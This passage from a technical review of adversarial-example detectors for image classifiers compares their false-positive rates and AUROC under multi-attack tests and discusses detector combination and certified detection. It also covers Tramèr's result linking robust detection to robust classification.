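The main tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, three supervised detectors (NSS, LID and KD+BU) and two unsupervised ones (MagNet and feature squeezing). The supervised detectors were trained only on PGD attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.03125 (about 8/255). All five detectors were then tested on PGD in three norms, FGSM, BIM, CW, DeepFool, HopSkipJump, Square and spatial transformation, in groups of one to 13 attacks.

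| Detector | MNIST: FPR at 95% detection | MNIST: AUROC | CIFAR-10: FPR at 95% detection | CIFAR-10: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS (supervised) | 29.3% | 0.907 | 66.1% | 0.718 |
| LID (supervised) | 41.1% | 0.854 | 81.8% | 0.640 |
| KD+BU (supervised) | 93.9% | 0.515 | 95.2% | 0.530 |
| MagNet | 29.8% | 0.934 | 69.7% | 0.646 |
| Feature squeezing | 71.3% | 0.728 | 73.6% | 0.664 |

On CIFAR-10, even the best detector would flag two clean images in three. No operator could use any of them at that detection rate.

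Ranking the detectors by AUROC instead of FPR reverses the order of two pairs. On MNIST, MagNet has a higher AUROC than NSS but a slightly higher FPR. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing has a higher AUROC than MagNet but flags more clean images.

The disagreement can be much larger within a single group. NSS had an AUROC of 0.825 and an FPR of 100% on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, BIM and PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.5. This could happen if, for example, 17.5% of attacked images scored below every clean image and the rest scored above every clean image. The AUROC would be 0.825, but catching 95% of attacks would require flagging every clean image.

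A single attack can also determine a detector's result. On CIFAR-10, the FPR of NSS was 17.2% at an L-infinity limit of 0.0625, 99.9% at 0.125, and 0.6% at 0.25. Only the 0.125 group included the Square attack, and NSS ranked most Square images below clean ones. If a detector caught the other 12 attacks every time and always missed Square, its average detection rate would be 92%, but an attacker who used Square would always succeed.

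### Are the two kinds really comparable?

Granese and colleagues conclude that most supervised and unsupervised detectors perform about equally well under the rule, with NSS as the exception. The averages are consistent with that, but detectors of the same kind differ widely. On MNIST, the supervised detectors range from 29% to 94% and the unsupervised ones from 30% to 71%. With only five detectors, the comparison depends more on which ones are included than on any difference between the two kinds.

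NSS's lead also depends on how the researchers averaged the results. They gave equal weight to L1 attacks, L2 attacks, L-infinity attacks and a fourth category that contains only spatial transformation. That one attack therefore counts for a quarter of the average, although it fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on only 24% of images. Without it, unsupervised detectors have the lowest average FPR on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing averages 71%, compared with 75% for NSS and 78% for MagNet. On MNIST, MagNet averages 15%, compared with 20% for NSS.

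The L1 attacks show most clearly what the worst-case rule itself adds, because they are all PGD and differ only in objective and size. The table shows the average FPR at 95% detection on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Cross-entropy | Kullback-Leibler | Fisher-Rao | Gini | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 75.7% | 76.0% | 75.6% | 78.2% | 81.6% |
| LID | 82.1% | 82.9% | 83.7% | 49.9% | 95.4% |
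| KD+BU | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| MagNet | 93.5% | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Feature squeezing | 25.1% | 24.9% | 24.6% | 67.6% | 64.8% |

Most of these detectors already failed against individual objectives, before the rule combined them. MagNet's FPR hardly changes under the rule because it could not detect attacks using any of the four objectives. Feature squeezing did fairly well except against the Gini attacks, a weakness that a test with cross-entropy alone would have missed. LID showed the opposite pattern, detecting Gini attacks most easily.

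In the last row, the FPR falls from 67.6% for the Gini version alone to 64.8% for all four versions together, even though catching all four versions of an image cannot be easier than catching one of them. Granese and colleagues explain that the two columns count different images. The Gini test excludes photographs on which the Gini attack fails, but the combined test includes them if another objective succeeds. At the largest L1 limit, cross-entropy attacks fooled the classifier on 95% of images, Gini attacks on 70% and Fisher-Rao attacks on 54%. Some of any difference between columns may therefore come from which photographs were included. Scoring all the columns on the photographs that every objective can attack successfully would remove this problem, but it would leave out many images.

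A more serious objection is that the researchers trained the supervised detectors on one PGD setting, so nearly every test attack was unknown to them. This is a fair test of whether knowledge of one attack carries over to others, and for KD+BU and LID it mostly did not. But it provides little evidence of how well the detectors would perform if an operator trained them on several attacks, which had some success in the toy experiment.

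Detection was poor even for attacks close to the training setting. Against cross-entropy versions of PGD, FGSM and BIM at the size used in training, LID had an FPR of 90% at 95% detection. In the 2021 benchmark, LID caught 94% of PGD examples of that size at an FPR of 1.8%. The addition of FGSM and BIM may explain much of the gap. The choice of training images may also explain some of it, because the detectors in the 2022 tests were trained on attacks on the classifier's own training images, where its activations may be unusually regular.

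The rule also assumes an attacker who can try several versions and loses nothing when the detector flags some of them. If the operator blocks a user after the first alarm, sending four versions is a bad plan, because a detector that independently catches each one 95% of the time will almost certainly flag at least one. However, the test is lenient on the detector because none of the attacks is designed to keep the detector score low.

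### Combining several detectors

If different attacks defeat different detectors, running several detectors together may help. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to combine them without further training, and *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) tested it extensively.

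Each detector k gives a probability qₖ that the input is adversarial. The combined score is a weighted average of these probabilities, with new weights for every input. The weights are those that solve

min over q of max over k of KL(qₖ ‖ q),

so the combined score q is as close as possible to whichever detector it differs from most. Only the highest and lowest probabilities affect the answer. If three detectors give 0.01 and the fourth gives 0.99, the combined score is 0.5, while an ordinary average would be about 0.26. One confident detector can therefore raise the alarm on its own, but it can also cause a false positive on its own.

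Granese and colleagues combined four small networks that take only the classifier's raw class scores as input. They trained each one on PGD examples made with one of the four objectives. The combined detector is therefore supervised, although the title calls the method "zero-shot" because the combining step needs no data.

The combined detector worked well when every test attack matched one of the networks. Against PGD with all four objectives and an L-infinity limit of 0.03125 on CIFAR-10, its FPR at 95% detection was 18.8%, compared with 46.7% for NSS. Without the Gini attacks, the rates were 0.0% and 37.6%. But with a limit of 0.125, the combined detector had an FPR of 7.8%, compared with 0.6% for NSS. Adding NSS to the pool lowered the combined detector's FPR to 3.2%, about five times that of NSS alone.

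The next table shows the FPR at 95% detection for some of the original attack groups, which include attacks that none of the four networks was trained on. Groups with FGSM, BIM or PGD use all four objectives.

| Attack group on CIFAR-10 | NSS | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 limit of 40 | 67.3% | 26.4% |
| DeepFool | 91.7% | 53.7% |
| CW, L2 | 90.8% | 92.3% |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD, L-infinity limit of 0.03125 | 55.3% | 59.8% |
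| FGSM, BIM and PGD, L-infinity limit of 0.25 | 0.6% | 8.8% |
| FGSM, BIM, PGD and Square, L-infinity limit of 0.125 | 99.9% | 40.8% |
| Spatial transformation | 38.8% | 52.4% |

Averaged over all the groups, as in the 2022 tests, the FPR is 53% for the combined detector and 66% for NSS. The lower figure is still far too high for use. The combined detector improves on NSS by avoiding total failures, such as the one with Square, but it produces more false positives where NSS was already good.

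The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule, because the four networks were trained on examples from four objectives at a limit of 0.125, while NSS was trained on examples at 0.03125. When Granese and colleagues varied the training limit, the combined detector's average FPR ranged from 48% at 0.0625 to 85% at 0.5, while NSS averaged 66% at both the smallest and the largest limits. A useful further test would be to train one network on all four objectives together.

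The SVHN results for NSS are inconclusive. For several tests, Granese and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.913 and an FPR of 0.0% at 95% detection. A detector that catches 95% of attacks with no false positives must have an AUROC of at least 0.95, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

The paper proves an upper bound on the combined detector's error for attacks outside the training data. The bound is the sum of the error on known attacks, a measure of how different the new attack is, and a term for any difference in how the two sets of inputs are labelled. Because the measure of difference ranges from 0 to 2 and an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing for a sufficiently different attack.

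### Recent tests and guarantees

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often test a detector on several attacks but generally report each one separately. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) gives accuracy for eight attacks, about 99.87% for seven and 99.80% for the other. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains on PGD and reports an AUROC for each of four other attacks. Kaul and colleagues also score attacks one at a time.

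Separate detection rates set a lower bound on the worst-case rate if they share a threshold and cover the same photographs. The share of photographs with at least one missed attack cannot exceed the sum of the separate miss rates. Ben Hmida and Khan trained a single NeuroTrace detector on six attacks. A 95% detection rate on each would guarantee only that the detector catches all six on at least 70% of the photographs. They say their test shows "multi-attack robustness" and avoid the term "attack-agnostic" because they had trained the detector on every attack in the test.

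When a detector is tested on several attacks, its weakest result deserves the most attention. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, the batch test by Zhou and colleagues detected 75% of batches from AutoAttack but only 20% of batches from BIM. At 2/255, the figures were 99.8% and 63%. Averaging the results for the two attacks would make the test look much more reliable than it is against an attacker who chooses BIM.

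A certified detector works without a list of attacks. An adversarial example lies within a distance ε of an original with a different label, so it also lies within ε of a boundary between classes. The detector flags every input that might be that close to a boundary, so it catches any attack of that size as long as the classifier labels the original correctly. The false positives are clean inputs that are also close to a boundary or cannot be proven to be far enough from one.

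*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds two detectors for L2 attacks from a bound on how quickly the classifier's output can change. On MNIST, both detected every attacked image in the tests. Their false positive rate (FPR) was below 3% for perturbation limits up to 0.2, but about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. On ImageNet, they detected at least 98.8% of attacks, with an FPR below 55% at a limit of 1.0. An older certified method already flagged every clean ImageNet image at a limit of 0.6.

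The low FPRs on MNIST occur at perturbation sizes where attacks rarely fool the classifier. In the 2022 tests by Granese and colleagues, cross-entropy PGD fooled a different MNIST classifier on about 1% of images at an L2 limit of 0.25, 12% at 1.0 and 63% at 2.0.

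## When the attacker knows about the detector

Most published detection rates come from attacks aimed at the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the detector will also try to evade it, and usually has many altered images to choose from. Suppose 1,000 altered versions of a photograph fool the classifier and the detector flags 990 of them. The detector has a 99% chance of catching a version picked at random, but an attacker who knows about the detector can always pick one of the ten it misses.

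The detection rate against the best-informed attackers can be as low as zero, and is at most the rate against attackers who don't know about the detector. To catch 95% of informed attacks, an operator has to lower the threshold and accept a higher false positive rate.

Both supervised and unsupervised detectors are vulnerable to an attacker who knows about them. A supervised detector learns from examples of known attacks, and an attack aimed at the detector itself is usually not among them. An unsupervised detector relies on the developer's guess about what attacks look like, so an informed attacker can look for changes that don't fit that guess.

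Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the density and uncertainty methods behind KD+BU. Attackers who knew about the detector could bypass all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The detectors by Grosse and Gong were both trained on attacked images. On MNIST, each caught at least 98% of CW examples from attackers who didn't account for it. Attackers who knew about the detector succeeded every time, with changes only 10% to 13% larger than an unprotected classifier required. On CIFAR-10, both detectors did poorly even against attackers who didn't know about them, with a false positive rate of 40% at a detection rate of 70%.

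### What counts as robust

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. This theorem is a more general reason to doubt new detectors than the ten failures, which don't prove that an eleventh detector will fail.

The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system f, which gives each input either a label or a flag, written ⊥. Take a clean input x with the correct label y. The system is robust on x at distance d if

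- f(x) = y, and
- f(x′) is either y or ⊥ for every x′ within distance d of x.

The system's robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean inputs that meet both conditions. A plain classifier cannot flag inputs, so its robust accuracy at distance d is the share of clean inputs for which it labels every x′ within d correctly.

A false positive counts as an error here because flagging the clean input violates the first condition. A detector that flags 36% of clean images therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 64%, however many attacks it catches. Without the first condition, a system that flagged every input would be perfectly robust.

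Papers on detectors rarely report this number, but Tramèr derives a lower bound from the rates they do report:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (F + M + E).

F is the false positive rate, M is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and E is the classifier's error rate on clean inputs. If all three are 5%, the robust accuracy is at least 85%. It could be higher, because one image can count towards more than one of the rates.

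### From a detector to a classifier

The theorem says that if a system has a certain robust accuracy with detection at distance d, one can build a plain classifier from it with at least the same robust accuracy at distance d/2. The new classifier labels an image z as follows:

1. Run f on z. If f gives a label, use it.
2. If f flags z, search all the images within d/2 of z for one that f doesn't flag, and use the label of that image.
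3. If no such image exists, pick a label at random.

If f is robust at distance d on a clean image x, and an attacker changes x into an image z at most d/2 away, then any label f gives z is correct, because z is within d of x.

If f flags z, the search will always find an unflagged image, because the clean image x is within d/2 of z and f does not flag it. The search may find a different unflagged image w first, but w is also within d/2 of z. By the triangle inequality, w is at most d from x, so the label that f gives w is also correct.

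The new classifier is therefore robust at d/2 on every image where the system was robust at d. It is at least as accurate on clean images, because it repeats every label that f gives them. The proof works only if f leaves x unflagged, so the definition must count false positives as errors.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is not a valid message, but can correct only one. The receiver corrects a message by picking the nearest valid one, which turns 001 back into 000 but turns a 000 that arrived as 011 into 111. In the theorem, the clean image is like the message sent, the attacker's change is like the noise, and searching for an unflagged image is like searching for the nearest valid message.

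### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at d/2 into a system that is robust with detection at d. The system flags an image if the classifier gives any other image within d/2 a different label, and otherwise outputs the classifier's label.

If the classifier is robust at d/2 on a clean image x, it correctly labels every image within d/2 of x, so the system accepts x and labels it correctly. Suppose an attacker moves x to z, up to d away. The image halfway between them is within d/2 of both x and z. Being within d/2 of x, it has the correct label, and if the system accepts z, then z has the same label as the halfway image.

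This system can have many false positives because it flags every clean image that has a differently labelled neighbour within d/2. For example, a classifier with 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 would give a detector for attacks of up to 16/255 with an FPR of between 18% and 25%.

The certified detectors for L2 attacks described earlier are similar to this construction, but practical. Tramèr also compared a certified detector with a certified classifier on CIFAR-10. The detector had a proven robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, while the classifier had 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. These results closely fit the factor of two, and no later attack can overturn them because they are proven.

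### Fourteen detectors and the records since

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Each detector's claimed robust accuracy at d implies that a classifier with the same robust accuracy exists at d/2. Tramèr compared this implied accuracy with that of the best classifiers known in 2022. The table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | Test | Implied robust accuracy at d/2 | Best classifier in 2022 |
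|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 limit of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| KD+BU | CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis, 2018 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity limit of 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Odds | CIFAR-10, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 limit of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than any then known. The gap was often wide, ranging from 2 to 74 percentage points. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Tramèr argues that the claims were more likely wrong, and several of the detectors had already failed against stronger attacks.

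Robust classifiers have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. The most robust on CIFAR-10 has an accuracy under attack of 75.28% at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues built it for *MeanSparse* (2024) by suppressing small variations in the activations of an already robust classifier. They also reported 87.28% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 limit of 0.5, and 62.12% on ImageNet at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Their method hides some of the gradient information that attacks rely on, so these figures may be slightly too high.

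The comparison still holds for many of the detectors. A classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit grows, so a claim that exceeds the record at a smaller limit also exceeds what classifiers have achieved at the larger one. The next table makes this comparison for the Mahalanobis detector and four others on the list, by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), Li and colleagues (2019), Ma and Liu (2019) and Yin and colleagues (2020).

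| Detector | Implied classifier | Recent best |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, 2018 | CIFAR-10: 81% at 10/255 | 75% at 8/255 |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 80% at 13/255 | 75% at 8/255 |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10: 96% at 2/255 | 95.2% on clean images |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 90% at an L2 limit of 0.85 | 87% at 0.5 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet: 76% at 5/255 | 62% at 4/255 |

JTLA is a sixth case. On MNIST, the paper claimed robustness to L2 changes of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could replace the digit with a different one.

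The other six are harder to check. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that current benchmarks test each classifier at a single perturbation size, and find that rankings change a lot at other sizes. Some of the smaller gaps from 2022 may well have closed. For instance, Ma and Liu's separate result on ImageNet implies 68% at 1/255, which the recent ImageNet classifier probably exceeds, since it scores 79% on clean images and 62% at 4/255.

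The records also suggest a rough minimum for the FPR against informed attackers. On CIFAR-10, for attacks of up to 16/255, the FPR, the detector's miss rate and the classifier's error rate on clean images must add up to at least 24.7%, unless the detector implies a classifier better than the record. If the detector misses 5% of attacks and the classifier mislabels 6% of clean images, the FPR is at least about 14%. With a classifier that mislabels only 0.5%, it is at least about 19%. A better robust classifier would lower these minimums.

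But they may not fall very far. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%. People do about as well, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer look like their original class. If that estimate is right, F + M + E at 16/255 would stay at or above about 10%.

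### The classifier that nobody could run

The classifier in the proof is far too slow to use. For a detector that is robust at 8/255, it would have to search all images within 4/255 of the input. On CIFAR-10, that allows up to nine values for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, or about 10²⁹³¹ images. One could object that a robust classifier this slow would not be very surprising, so a detector need not be suspect just because it implies one.

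Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness without more data. Classifiers trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images can reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of those images but do much worse on attacked versions of new images, which suggests that they lack data more than computing power. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and it does all its extra computation after training, when it can no longer learn.

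This reply is based on experience, and the theorem doesn't rule out a fast robust detector for a problem where every robust classifier is slow. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that there is a task on which a defender who computes after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model of a certain size. But they built the task for the proof, and it is generative, meaning that an input can have many correct answers. For image classifiers, they cite a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues, who tested several defences that do extra computation on each input and found none that improved on fixed classifiers. The objection is sound in principle, but there is little evidence for it on images.

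### Attacks without a distance

The theorem only covers attacks whose size obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches do not meet this condition if their size is measured as the number of neighbouring pixels they cover. Two small patches in opposite corners can turn one image into another, but no single patch of their combined size could do the same. The theorem therefore does not apply to patch detectors such as SpaNN.

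*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) sets no limit on how much the attacker can change an input, but assumes that both attacker and defender have limited resources. It compares detecting a bad input with spending extra effort to answer it correctly, and proves that these two defences are equivalent for classification. They are not equivalent for generative tasks, and the paper gives an example in which a defender can answer correctly but provably cannot detect the attack. The classification result suggests that the link between detecting and classifying is not just a product of measuring distances, though it does not extend Tramèr's factor of two to patches.

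### Detectors that promise less

Some researchers make no claims about informed attackers, so the theorem doesn't contradict their results. A detector can catch 95% of the PGD examples in a test and still have a robust accuracy of zero. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats those results as estimates of worst-case performance, which the researchers may not have intended. The comparison shows that most of the published detection rates are implausible as rates against informed attackers, but not that they were wrong for the attacks tested.

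The narrower claim can still be useful where nobody is trying to evade the detector, as with classifiers of physics data. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), which deals with such classifiers, reports that a detector cut the success rate of attacks from about 70% to between 5% and 8%, using attacks generated in other training runs. That is evidence about those attacks, and an informed attacker might do much better.

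Raghuram and colleagues did test JTLA against informed attackers. On CIFAR-10 it missed at most 19% of the attacks at an FPR of up to 20%. These figures and the classifier's 5% error rate give the 56% in the table. Tramèr concludes that the attack was probably too weak, so testing with an informed attacker is not enough unless the attack is also strong.

### With or without attack data

The proof does not depend on how the detector was trained, because the construction uses only the finished system's outputs. A supervised and an unsupervised detector with the same robust accuracy therefore imply that equally robust classifiers exist. The 12 detectors with implausible claims include supervised ones, such as LID and Mahalanobis, and unsupervised ones, such as feature squeezing and JTLA.

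If anything, a strong claim for an unsupervised detector should be more surprising than one for a supervised detector. The most robust classifiers are robust because they were trained on attacked images, and a highly robust unsupervised detector combined with an ordinary classifier would imply a robust classifier trained without them.

### Recent detectors against informed attackers

Several detector papers from 2026 consider attackers who know about the detector. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far accept that detection can remain as hard as robust classification when the attacker knows everything, and they recommend attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attacks succeed. On CIFAR-10, their verifier detects 39% of PGD attacks at an FPR of 5%, with a classifier error rate of about 7%. By Tramèr's formula, these figures imply a classifier with a robust accuracy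 of at least 27% at 4/255. The result is believable because 27% is far below the 79% already known in 2022, but the verifier offers little protection, since it misses 61% of the attacks.

Other results are harder to check in this way. For *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report AUROCs but no FPRs. An AUROC alone gives no useful bound on robust accuracy, and Tramèr left out papers that reported only AUROCs. Zhou and colleagues give the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector, but they test inputs in batches, so their detection rates don't fit a formula for single inputs.

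The formula can also show how far a result on fixed attacks is from a claim about informed ones. In tests with L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, Ben Hmida and Khan's detector had an FPR of at most 2.5% at 95% detection. If informed attackers with the same limit could do no better than the fixed attacks, the result would imply a CIFAR-10 classifier whose robust accuracy at a limit of 0.15 is 92.5% minus its error rate on clean images. That limit is about 38/255, nearly five times the one at which the record classifier reaches 75%.
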